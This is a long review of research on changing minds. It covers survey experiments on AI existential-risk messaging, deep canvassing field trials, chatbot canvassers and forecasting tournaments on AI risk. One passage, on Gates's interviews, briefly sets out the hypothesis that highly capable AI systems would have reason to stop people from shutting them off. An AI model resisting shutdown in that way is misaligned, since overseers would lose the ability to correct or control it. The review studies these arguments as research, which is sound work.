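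Doomsday readers and the others differ by roughly half a point on the first two questions. Hou and colleagues treat a half-point difference on a five-point scale as small but meaningful.

The question on losing control is the closest to AI risk, but its before-and-after figures are misleading because Hou and colleagues used different statements the second time. Before reading, people judged fairly mild claims, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement dropped in every group, but it dropped least among the Doomsday readers. They ended up 0.15 to 0.27 points above the people who read about language models and 0.55 to 0.61 above those who read about recommendation systems.

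The gap is probably smaller for language models because that packet was not entirely neutral on this question. It included an article saying that nobody fully understands how the models work, and one of the later statements was that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands. The groups also differed slightly by the end, because the reading test removed 3% of the Doomsday readers but 19% of the readers of one language-model packet. Hou and colleagues report no test of these gaps between packets, so the sizes are rough.

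The Doomsday packet did not change people's overall view of whether AI will replace human workers, and the data favour no change by about seven to one. The packet therefore did not make people more pessimistic about everything to do with AI.

### Headlines in three large experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the largest and most careful tests, with 10,800 people across three experiments. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 3,000 people split between the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses and plans before collecting data, so they could not choose the most flattering analysis afterwards.

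In each experiment, three groups of participants saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were all about AI as a threat to human existence, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style constant.

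The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale for this question, and ratings on it rose by 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range.

The ten-point result has a *p*-value of 0.04, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. But Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and testing that many at this threshold would produce three or four false positives on average even if no headline had any effect. After they corrected for this, the *p*-value rose to 0.25, while both five-point results remained significant.

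The wording of the question is a bigger problem. People rated "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone who thinks AI could in principle wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't might give a high answer or a low one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and about impact. Their clearest result comes from the vaguest of the three questions, so it is weak evidence about how likely people think extinction is.

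The experiments were meant to test whether talk of extinction distracts the public from the harms AI already causes. They showed no consistent sign that it does. In the first experiment, existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, though this effect was not reliable in the third. People in every group, including those who read the existential headlines, thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. A reader who became a little more worried about extinction was therefore typically still more worried about misinformation or jobs.

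### Messages people say they would act on

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to find out which warnings about AI would prompt Americans to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 people in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

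Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction came last overall. They were last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but their method supports a narrower claim. Respondents had to choose between messages, so one theme had to come last even if all six were effective or none was. The method also measures what people pick in a survey, not what they do. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected this worry to politics, and often felt it was up to them to retrain.

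The survey also did not measure any change in views. Marta, the imaginary pharmacist, could pick a message about her niece's job prospects as the most compelling and still raise her estimate of extinction risk after reading the one about extinction. The result is useful to someone planning a campaign on AI in general, but it does not contradict Hoes and Gilardi.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* is the author's summary of an Oxford master's dissertation that also separates belief from support for action. The study compared how emotional appeals affected 1,200 Americans. Fear and the credibility of the message mattered most for raising perceived risk. Convincing people that regulation could work seemed to matter even more than fear for winning their support for it.

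### Who moves, and whether the change lasts

The largest rises in people's probability estimates, 6.8 points for news items and about six at Harvard, come from studies with no control group. AI Impacts included a decoy and found a rise of 1.3 points, but its arguments were much shorter than an article or a talk. Hou and colleagues used long readings and random assignment, but didn't ask for a probability. A controlled test in which people read a full article and then estimate the risk would show whether the true rise is closer to one point or to seven.

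The evidence that newcomers change their views more is only suggestive. It comes mainly from the Harvard table. Field's experts, who barely moved, fit the pattern, as do the readers in Hou and colleagues' experiment, who had no technical background and shifted by about half a point on some questions. But most participants in the AI Impacts polls were presumably newcomers too, and about two-thirds of them gave exactly the same estimate after reading. Newcomers may also be the most easily moved back by the next article they read.

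None of these researchers reports contacting participants again. The Existential Risk Observatory says it did not investigate how long the effect lasted, and mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. Field lists the lack of a later check as a limitation. Hoes and Gilardi used new people for every experiment, and Kestin and Soares collected no names or contact details. These studies therefore can't show what share of any message's effect lasted. The effects of one-off messages on other issues often fade within weeks.

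Researchers who used Prolific could run a follow-up without much difficulty, because it lets them invite the same participants back, but they would need more people. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many participants, so if the Doomsday effect had halved after a month, Hou and colleagues would have needed nearly 400 readers of that packet, rather than 97, to measure it equally well.

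## What is deep canvassing, and how long do its effects last?

Researchers who study deep canvassing usually contact participants again, sometimes months later, unlike those who tested articles and talks on AI risk. However, their work has been on other issues.

Gay rights campaigners developed deep canvassing after 52% of California voters approved a ban on same-sex marriage in 2008. The campaigners' polls and focus groups had predicted that the ban would fail. According to The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, Dave Fleischer of the Los Angeles LGBT Center then sent canvassers into the neighbourhoods where the campaign had done worst, to ask people why they had voted for the ban. Over thousands of conversations, the canvassers found that none of their ideas about persuasion worked, but that telling personal stories and asking voters for theirs seemed to shift people's views.

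### Ten minutes on a doorstep

According to *Deep Canvassing Primer* (Fleischer, Keating and colleagues, 2016), a guide by campaigners and researchers, a conventional canvasser hurries through a script in under 30 seconds. A deep canvass takes about ten minutes, and the voter does more of the talking.

The canvasser begins by asking what the voter thinks of a policy, often as a rating from 0 to 10. A scale lets someone who is mostly opposed show a little doubt, which a yes-or-no question would hide. The canvasser then asks for the reasons for the rating, without correcting the voter or showing disapproval. Some teams also play a short video with arguments from both sides.

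Then the canvasser and voter exchange stories. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes an experiment on immigration in which canvassers talked about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants. They also asked voters to recall a time when someone showed them compassion they badly needed. The teams had spent about six weeks testing prompts. They dropped one about a time when the voter had shown compassion to someone else, because canvassers felt it gave voters less sense of an immigrant's situation.

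The canvasser then asks questions that help the voter connect the stories to the policy, ideally in the voter's own words. The canvasser waits until after these questions to address common misconceptions and explain why he or she supports the policy. At the end, the canvasser asks for the rating again and asks whether the conversation changed the voter's mind.

Suppose a canvasser called Ruth asks a voter called Paul to rate how strongly he agrees that people who came to the country illegally as children should be allowed to stay. Paul gives it a 3. Ruth asks why he didn't say 0, and he says that rules are rules, but the children had no choice. She tells him about a friend who learned at 16 that she had no papers and couldn't get a driving licence. Then she asks whether anyone ever helped him when he needed it. Paul remembers the winter he lost his job, when his landlord let him pay the rent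 two months late. Ruth asks what would have happened if the landlord had stuck to the lease. Paul says that he would have lost his home, and that perhaps these young people are asking for the same sort of patience. When Ruth asks him to rate the statement again, he gives it a 6.

That 6 is poor evidence that Paul has changed his mind, because he gave it to a friendly stranger who plainly hoped for a higher number, which creates a very strong demand effect. To test whether his view has changed, researchers have to ask him later, in a survey that seems unrelated to Ruth.

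Kalla and Broockman think people resist persuasion to protect their self-image, and that the method works because it provokes less resistance. Giving in to an argument can mean admitting a mistake or feeling manipulated. Arguments are also easy to answer. A person who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that they still compete for jobs, but there is no obvious reply to the story about the driving licence.

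### A fraudulent study and a real one

In 2014 *Science* published what looked like strong evidence for the method. Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a prominent political scientist at Columbia University, reported that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser greatly changed people's attitudes to same-sex marriage, and that the change lasted at least nine months. The result inspired new campaigns and redirected funding.

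David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two graduate students who had studied under Green, found irregularities in LaCour's data while preparing a follow-up study of the Center's canvassing, as *LA LGBT Center's canvassing conversations reduce transphobia, study finds* (2016) recounts. Green asked for a retraction, and *Science* withdrew the paper on 28 May 2015. According to PBS, LaCour denied the accusations but could not produce the original data, which he said had been destroyed. The Center's volunteers had in fact knocked on doors, but no trustworthy evidence remained of what their conversations achieved.

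Broockman and Kalla went ahead with their own experiment in Miami. The county had recently passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, and campaigners feared a backlash. The researchers invited about 68,000 registered voters by post to take a series of online surveys, which they presented as general opinion research. They randomly split the 1,825 people who completed the first survey into two groups by household. Canvassers visited one group to talk about transgender people and the other to talk about recycling, and reached 501 people across both groups.

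The recycling conversations acted as a placebo. Many people don't answer the door, and those who do may differ from those who don't. An unvisited control group would have included both kinds of people, while everyone who talked about transgender rights had answered the door. Because canvassers knocked on both groups' doors, the researchers could limit the comparison to people who answered.

The follow-up surveys came three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months after the canvassing, and 385 of the 501 people (77%) answered the last one. Each survey hid a few questions about transgender people among dozens on other subjects. Broockman and Kalla looked for signs that participants had connected the surveys with the canvassers, and found none.

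People who had talked about transgender rights felt about ten points warmer towards transgender people, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the comparison group did. For comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference between the groups remained in every survey, including the one at three months. Both transgender canvassers and other canvassers were effective, whereas LaCour's paper had credited the lasting change to gay canvassers.

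After three days and three weeks, the two groups supported the law equally. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know the word "transgender", which canvassers had explained to the other group. From the six-week survey onwards they defined the word in the question, and the people who had talked about transgender rights were then 0.36 points more supportive than the recycling group on a scale from −3 to 3. Researchers who change a question midway can try different wordings until they get the result they want, but Broockman and Kalla had registered their plan before that survey.

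In the same survey, Broockman and Kalla showed everyone one of three attack advertisements from campaigns elsewhere. Support for the law fell in both groups, but the gap between them was still 0.40 points. By three months the effect of the advertisements had worn off and the gap was 0.30. These comparisons used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction. Under the more common two-tailed test, neither gap would be statistically significant. The evidence that warmer feelings last is therefore stronger than the evidence that the added support for the law lasts.

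The Miami experiment measured average change, so a rise of ten points could mean that the conversations changed one mind in ten, as campaigners often say, or that many people moved slightly. Fleischer and colleagues, who include Broockman and Kalla, apply the one-in-ten figure to the people who had the full conversation. They were about 70% of those who came to the door, so the figure works out to about seven in every 100 who opened the door.

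Fewer than 3% of the invited voters joined the study, so its results describe people who fill in surveys and open their doors to strangers. Others might have reacted differently.

### With and without the stories

The Miami experiment could not show which part of the conversation mattered. Kalla and Broockman tested this in autumn 2018 with community groups in central Tennessee and two parts of California. Canvassers reached 2,374 people, who got either the full conversation about unauthorised immigrants, the same conversation without the exchange of stories, or a one-minute placebo on another subject. The version without stories still included arguments and corrections of common misconceptions, much like a traditional political canvass.

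Two other experiments dealt with attitudes towards transgender people in four cities in Georgia, Ohio, Florida and Arizona. In one, from 2016, door-to-door canvassers either exchanged stories and showed a video of a transgender woman describing a confrontation over a restaurant's toilets, or only showed and discussed the video. In the other, canvassers exchanged stories by phone.

| Experiment | Content | Average length (minutes) | Average effect (*d*) | Last follow-up |
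|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami | Stories and video | about 10 | 0.16 | 3 months |
| Immigrants | Stories and arguments | 11 | 0.08 | 3–6 months |
| Immigrants | Arguments only | 5 | 0.02 | 3–6 months |
| Transgender people, four cities | Stories and video | 10.5 | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, four cities | Video story only | 7.7 | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, by phone | Stories | 6.6 | 0.04 | 1 month |

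These effects are averages over all the follow-up surveys and include people who answered the door or phone but declined to talk. The effect on people who began the conversation was therefore larger, 0.22 in Miami and 0.12 in the full immigration version, but all these effects are small. With a *d* of 0.08, the average person who got the full conversation scores higher than about 53% of the placebo group, compared with 50% if the conversation had no effect.

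The immigration experiment has the longest follow-up, about four and a half months for the average participant. The full conversation raised support for pro-immigrant policies by 0.11 after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 at the last survey, so about 73% of the initial effect remained. The effect on prejudice shrank by a similar proportion, from 0.07 to 0.05, and was no longer statistically significant at the last survey. Effects this small are hard to measure precisely, which is probably why the policy figure fell and then rose. Their persistence is still impressive, because the canvassing took place before the 2018 midterm elections, when President Trump was repeatedly warning voters about a caravan of migrants.

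People in the placebo group strongly supported 29% of the pro-immigrant policies in the survey, and people who got the full conversation strongly supported 33%. The share of policies that people supported at all rose by only about two points, so the conversations seem to have strengthened existing support more than they won over opponents.

The arguments alone had no detectable effect, and the difference between the two versions was statistically significant. The full version also took more than twice as long, so the extra time could explain some of the difference. Kalla and Broockman reply that in their four-city doorstep experiment, the longer conversation did no better than the shorter one. That only partly answers the objection, because both of those conversations contained a story. Other kinds of experiment provide evidence on the separate question of whether listening or information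 makes conversations persuasive more generally.

Kalla and Broockman expected the four-city experiment to have a smaller effect than the one in Miami because the local groups had less practice with long conversations. The phone version had about half the effect of the doorstep versions. It reduced prejudice by about as much after a month as after a week. Its effect on policy views was so small that it was statistically significant only when the researchers averaged the two surveys. In both experiments, the effects were about the same on questions people answered after watching an opposing advertisement.

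### Whose story matters

Fleischer's team at first put most weight on the voter's own story. When they called voters back six to nine months later, the voters remembered what they themselves had said and that the canvassers had been nice, but not the canvassers' stories. *Deep Canvassing Primer* therefore warns against thinking of the canvasser's story as the main ingredient. That story was meant to make voters comfortable enough to tell their own.

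Later experiments suggest otherwise. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) ran three field studies and a survey experiment to test separately the kinds of story used in these conversations. Canvassers could ask voters to recall a similar experience of their own, ask them to describe the experience of someone in the group, or let them hear a group member's story. Hearing a group member's story was enough to produce a lasting change, and leaving out the other two did not weaken the effect. The video-only conversations in the four cities had already suggested this.

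People may well forget the story that changed their mind, so what they remember months later doesn't reliably show what persuaded them. Kalla now says that the canvasser's story matters most, and that its quality matters more than who tells it.

### Ordinary campaign contact

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on whether campaign letters, calls, door-knocking and advertising change which candidate Americans choose in a general election. The average effect was zero, and nine new experiments of their own supported this finding.

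There are exceptions. Scholars Strategy Network (2017) describes a US Senate race in which careful targeting produced 9.3 votes per 100 conversations. In Oregon in 2008, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters to find those who agreed with it, then told them by post that the sitting senator did not. That changed some votes, and the voters only had to learn the senator's position, not change their minds about abortion.

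Comparing deep canvassing with ordinary campaigns is a little unfair to the campaigns, because the two try to change different things. Voters in a general election usually have a party to guide them and have heard plenty about the candidates, while many people in Miami had perhaps given transgender people little thought. A 2020 experiment offers a fairer comparison. Canvassers exchanged stories with voters by phone and gave their personal reasons for supporting Joe Biden. The Assembly reports a gain of 3.1 Biden supporters per 100 completed calls. That is only about 20 of the 695 voters they spoke with, so the true rate could easily be somewhat higher or lower, but the reported gain is larger than the average campaign contact achieves.

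### Abortion

Deep canvassing does not always work. In 2015, volunteers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center tried to increase support for legal abortion and reduce stigma against women who have had one. Their conversations also lasted about ten minutes, and they asked voters to talk about mistakes in their own relationships. Broockman, Kalla and a colleague measured the effect with the same design as in Miami, including placebo conversations about recycling.

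The abortion canvassing had no detectable effect after one week or five. Canvassers contacted only about 450 people, but people's answers to the first survey predicted their later ones well enough to give a precise estimate. The data rule out any benefit larger than a *d* of about 0.05, which is less than a third of the Miami effect. The volunteers came from the organisation that had pioneered the method, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. People may hold firmer views on abortion, or the stories about relationships may not have connected well with the policy. The experiment tested only one script, so it can't separate these explanations.

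A 2018 experiment in Maine tried a different approach to the same issue. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* explains that organisations struggle to match appeals to people's moral values because it is hard to predict who holds which values. So Planned Parenthood's canvassers listened for each voter's values during the conversation and then framed the case to fit. To someone who had talked about fairness, a canvasser might say that women who end a pregnancy deserve fair treatment. The Assembly reports strong evidence that people became more willing to act, for instance by writing to Congress, but inconclusive results on policy views and stigma. The canvassers may have energised people who already agreed with them.

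Canvassers often can't tell whether they are changing people's minds. In 2024 Down Home North Carolina, a progressive group, ran a large deep canvassing campaign on abortion before the governor's election. By the end of August its canvassers had knocked on 114,000 doors and had about 14,500 conversations. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, had knocked on more than 3,000 doors in four months and estimated that she had shifted about 20 people's views. There was no control group, so no one can say whether her estimate is too high or too low. Fleischer and colleagues warn that a programme can produce many encouraging anecdotes without working, and recommend at least 400 conversations for a proper test.

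### Prisons and policing

Broockman and Kalla ran most of the experiments described so far, so trials by other researchers are especially useful. In one, a community organisation in Los Angeles County had more than 1,400 conversations with voters in mostly white neighbourhoods about holding fewer people in jail. Canvassers explicitly discussed racism against Black people in the criminal justice system in half of these conversations and did not mention race in the other half. A third group of voters had placebo conversations.

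The published paper, *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025), reports that both versions increased support for reducing the jail population after one week. The effects were limited after participants had seen an opposing message, and also after six months. By contrast, most of the effect in the immigration experiment remained after a similar period.

Earlier accounts of the trial differ on which version worked. *Changing Dominant Carceral Attitudes* (Brock-Petroshius, 2024), a conference summary, reports that after one week, only the version without race had increased support for reducing the jail population. After two months and an opposing message from the Sheriff's department, that effect had vanished, but the version that discussed racism had increased support. Brock-Petroshius's doctoral dissertation on the trial, which has the same title, describes the two versions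 as about equally effective, with limited effects after two months.

The conference summary takes the reversal as a sign that discussing racism protected people against the opposing message. That is possible, but it would be surprising if a conversation had no effect in the first week and then worked two months later. Chance tends to produce small effects that appear in different groups at different times. It is safer to conclude that the conversations helped somewhat at first and that much of the gain did not last.

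### Chatbots as canvassers

Canvassers need training, and they spend much of their time at doors that nobody opens. A chatbot avoids both problems, so several teams have tested whether one can hold this kind of conversation.

Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with an AI system about immigration or, as a placebo, about their smartphone preferences. Immediately afterwards, the immigration conversation reduced prejudice (*d* = 0.12) and increased support for pro-immigrant policies (*d* = 0.14). Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100. If answers had a standard deviation of about 25 points, that would be a *d* of 0.10, so most of the effect on prejudice would have lasted.

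These effects are roughly the same size as those of human canvassers, but the comparison is loose. The chatbot's participants had agreed to take part in an online study and stayed for the conversation, while the doorstep averages include people who declined to talk.

Costello and colleagues also examined the transcripts. Attitudes changed most in conversations where the AI asked about the person's experience with immigration, the person said they had none, and the AI then told a specific immigrant's story. Purely informational exchanges did not predict change. This agrees with the field experiments on stories, but Costello and colleagues did not randomly assign these sequences, and people with no experience of immigration may have had less settled opinions.

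A second study found that the effects faded faster. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) randomised 2,877 Americans in November 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, discussed transgender rights with participants for about six exchanges, adapting its case to their answers to an earlier questionnaire about their moral values. The control group had no conversation. The researchers surveyed participants again a week later.

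| Outcome | Effect immediately | Effect after one week | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards transgender people (0–100) | 3.9 | 1.7 | 43% |
| Agreement with statements on rights (index) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 99% |
| Willingness to act (index) | 0.23 | 0.04 | 19% |

None of the one-week effects in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect on the agreement index stayed about the same size, but it was no longer significant because more than half of the participants did not return, which made the estimate much less precise. The effect on willingness to act shrank the most. It may also have been the most inflated initially, because the chatbot was instructed to suggest action at the end, and participants rated how likely they were to sign a petition immediately afterward.

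Dropout affected the immediate results too. About 12% of the people assigned to the chatbot quit before the first outcome questions, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If people who disliked the subject were more likely to leave, that alone could have produced an apparent effect. The raw gap in warmth shrank from 5.2 points to 3.9 once Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for earlier attitudes and dropout. A placebo conversation of similar length would probably have evened out both the dropout and the attention each group received.

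Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, had the same problem with a simpler program. They used a social media bot to try to reproduce the results of doorstep conversations about transgender people. The bot detected what a person was talking about and replied with prepared messages containing information and other people's experiences. The estimated effect was positive and significant after statistical adjustments. But more people dropped out of one group than the other, and when the researchers calculated the range of effects possible given this dropout, it included zero.

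The chatbot evidence is therefore promising but uneven. The study with a matched placebo conversation found an effect that lasted five weeks, while the study with no placebo found effects that were mostly no longer detectable after one week. The studies also differed in topic and in how the chatbot argued, so the placebo may not explain the difference. Both used models about two years old or more. Newer models may converse better, but it is unknown whether their effects last longer.

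### Climate change and AI risk

The issues in these experiments mostly concern how people treat a particular group, and there is little evidence on technical issues. Neighbours United, a Canadian environmental group, publishes a deep canvassing script on climate change, but no controlled trial of deep canvassing on climate appears to exist.

There also appears to be no such trial on AI risk. A researcher could copy the Miami design almost unchanged, with placebo conversations and surveys that seem unrelated to the conversations. The script would be harder to write because, while Ruth could tell Paul about a friend without papers, no canvasser knows anyone who has lived through a loss of human control over AI.

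## Do hours of discussion change views of AI risk?

In 2022, one interviewer talked with each of 97 AI scientists about AI risk for up to an hour. About half of those who answered a later email said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. In 2022 and 2023, forecasters who disagreed about AI risk debated it for weeks or months, but their estimates barely changed.

### An hour with an interviewer

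Vael Gates, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, did the interviews during a postdoctoral fellowship (Stanford profile, *Vael Gates*). According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of the 97 researchers at random from submissions to two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The other five came through recommendations. Random selection should give a more varied group than the audience of a talk on AI risk, although the researchers still had to agree to take part.

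Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked when, if ever, the researcher expected very general AI systems, perhaps able to do every current human job. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates describes the core of the conversation as presenting arguments for concern and discussing the researcher's views on them. The two arguments were that highly intelligent systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have a reason to stop people from shutting them off. Researchers often objected that developers would catch such problems in testing or design the system's goals to prevent them.

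Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. She asked them two yes-or-no questions, whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Of those who replied, 51% (about 42 people) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (about 12 people) reported taking new actions.

A "yes" on beliefs does not show which way a person's beliefs moved, or how far. A researcher who left the interview convinced that the arguments were silly could truthfully say yes, and so could one who had only learned that some people work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. If the 42 people had each raised their estimate of AI risk by ten points, the average rise among those who replied would be about five points. The 51% would be the same if half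 of the 42 had gone up by a point and half down by a point, leaving the average unchanged.

The question also has the weakness that Graham and Coppock found in direct questions about attitude change. The person asking was the interviewer, who hoped to interest researchers in alignment, so someone who enjoyed the conversation might well say yes out of politeness.

The study also had no control group, and researchers who had never spoken to Gates may have changed their beliefs about AI over those months too. ChatGPT does not explain the changes, because the follow-up took place between about July and September 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November.

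The answers are still somewhat informative. People tend to say yes out of politeness, so the 49% who said no are easier to believe than the 51% who said yes, though some who said no may have forgotten where a new idea came from. The high response rate suggests that an hour of being challenged on their own field did not put the researchers off. It also means that non-response can't have distorted the result much. Even if all 15 people who did not answer the email, or never received it, had said no, the share saying yes would fall only from 51% to 43%.

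New actions are more concrete than beliefs, and in principle a colleague could confirm them. Oddly, none of the people who reported a new action had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment. Their actions may have been small, such as reading a paper, or people may be bad at predicting what they will do.

### Signs of change during the interview

Gates also asked 58 of the researchers during the interview whether they had changed their mind about anything. Of these, 24 (41%) said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave an ambiguous answer. The 41% is too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 had done so, the share would be 25%.

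People who said yes at this point were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a rank correlation of 0.49 among 50 people, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Gates concludes that an interviewer can usefully ask the question at the end of a conversation, which is fair if the aim is to predict what people will say later. But each person gave both answers to the same interviewer, so a habit of agreeing could explain the correlation as easily as a real change of mind.

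The transcripts contain a sign of change that does not rely on self-reports. Thirty researchers said at some point that very general AI would never happen, but nine of them also estimated when it would. Four said more than 200 years away, three said 50 to 200 years, and two said under 50. Gates checked four of these transcripts, and in each the researcher had said "never" first. This change concerns when such AI might arrive, not how dangerous it would be. Gates also defined the technology loosely, so some of the nine may have come to understand the question better rather than changed their minds.

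Gates found little that predicted who would be affected. Neither when a researcher expected very general AI nor sympathy with the arguments predicted a lasting effect. People who did not expect such AI at all rarely said they had changed their minds, although that pattern was weak. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares found the largest rises among people who knew the arguments least. In Gates's interviews, having heard of AI safety or alignment had almost no correlation with saying one's mind had changed (−0.06 and −0.02). Gates suspects that the interviews had more lasting effects on newcomers, but says it is hard to tell.

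### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to quantify persuasion. About half of the 169 forecasters were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead. The others were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

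Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which people worked in teams to refine their forecasts and reasons. The organisers gave prizes for good written rationales, so participants had a reason to persuade. Accuracy was harder to reward because nobody in 2022 could check a forecast about 2100, so for distant questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which each person also predicts what the other forecasters will say and earns more for getting closer. For example, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% but correctly predicts that the typical superforecaster will say 0.4% scores well on that prediction.

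The typical forecasts for AI by 2100 were far apart:

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially moved the other. They say this would be puzzling if people were methodically weighing clues about the distant future. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since they would never be embarrassed by learning the right answer. As evidence, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how high other people's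 long-term forecasts would be.

The believers' overestimate of how many people agreed with them is better evidence of bias than the gap between their short-term and long-term forecasts. A person who expects dangerous AI to arrive in 2060 should have ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100, even without bias. The overestimate is harder to explain without bias and suggests that the believers had spent much of their time with one another, though they could still be right about AI.

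Hadshar also reports that, within both groups, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. That would be a reason to trust the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events as far off as 2100, but there is little evidence on whether they are. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another's forecasts, which they may do well because they are a small group who often discuss them.

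Some readers thought the tournament was not a fair test of persuasion. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction, and that two months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Another reader thought few of the experts had deep knowledge of machine learning.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

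The institute designed its next project partly to answer those complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the project brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" people in April and May 2023. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction caused by AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Staff of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also funded the project, recommended many of them.

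The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them joined question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. Each had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for questions that might settle their disagreement. Between calls they argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in if the tone became combative. The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

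Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below a trillion dollars a year. The definition excludes a loss of human control in which most people survive, so the forecasts cover fewer outcomes than the term "AI risk" does in most of this discussion.

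| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics (11) | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned (11) | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell slightly, so it isn't clear which way they moved as a group. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

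In relative terms, the sceptics' median rose by only a fifth, and the concerned group's fell by the same proportion, from 25% to 20%. Percentage points can understate changes among the sceptics, because someone who starts at 0.1% could decide that the danger is five times as likely and still move by less than half a point.

Six of the concerned lowered their forecasts and nobody in the group raised theirs, which looks more like persuasion, but the six mostly gave other reasons. Three credited the response of policymakers and the public to AI in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, which accounts for more than half of the drop in the group's mean. Another went from 25% to 20%, as did the group's median. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one moved some probability from catastrophe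 to an AI takeover that humanity survives, and one gave no reason.

Perhaps one or two of the 11 concerned participants changed their forecasts because of something like an argument. The project had no control group of concerned people who spent those eight weeks on something else, so we can't tell how much the others' forecasts would have changed without the discussions. The median in a group of 11 is also just one person's answer.

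### Did they understand each other?

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best three arguments on each side. The sceptics' and concerned participants' lists matched well. Both groups said the sceptics' best arguments were that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for AI risk rests on theory without real examples. As the best arguments for concern, both listed the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of alignment and the commercial pressure on companies to be careless.

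The concerned participants' account of the sceptics' views left out two points: that 2100 is too soon, and that there is little evidence AI would want to harm people in large numbers. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics had also missed an argument, that survival itself requires many things to go right. Only one concerned participant had made that argument, though, so it was hardly central. In a stricter test, outside judges would guess which accounts were written by people who held the views described.

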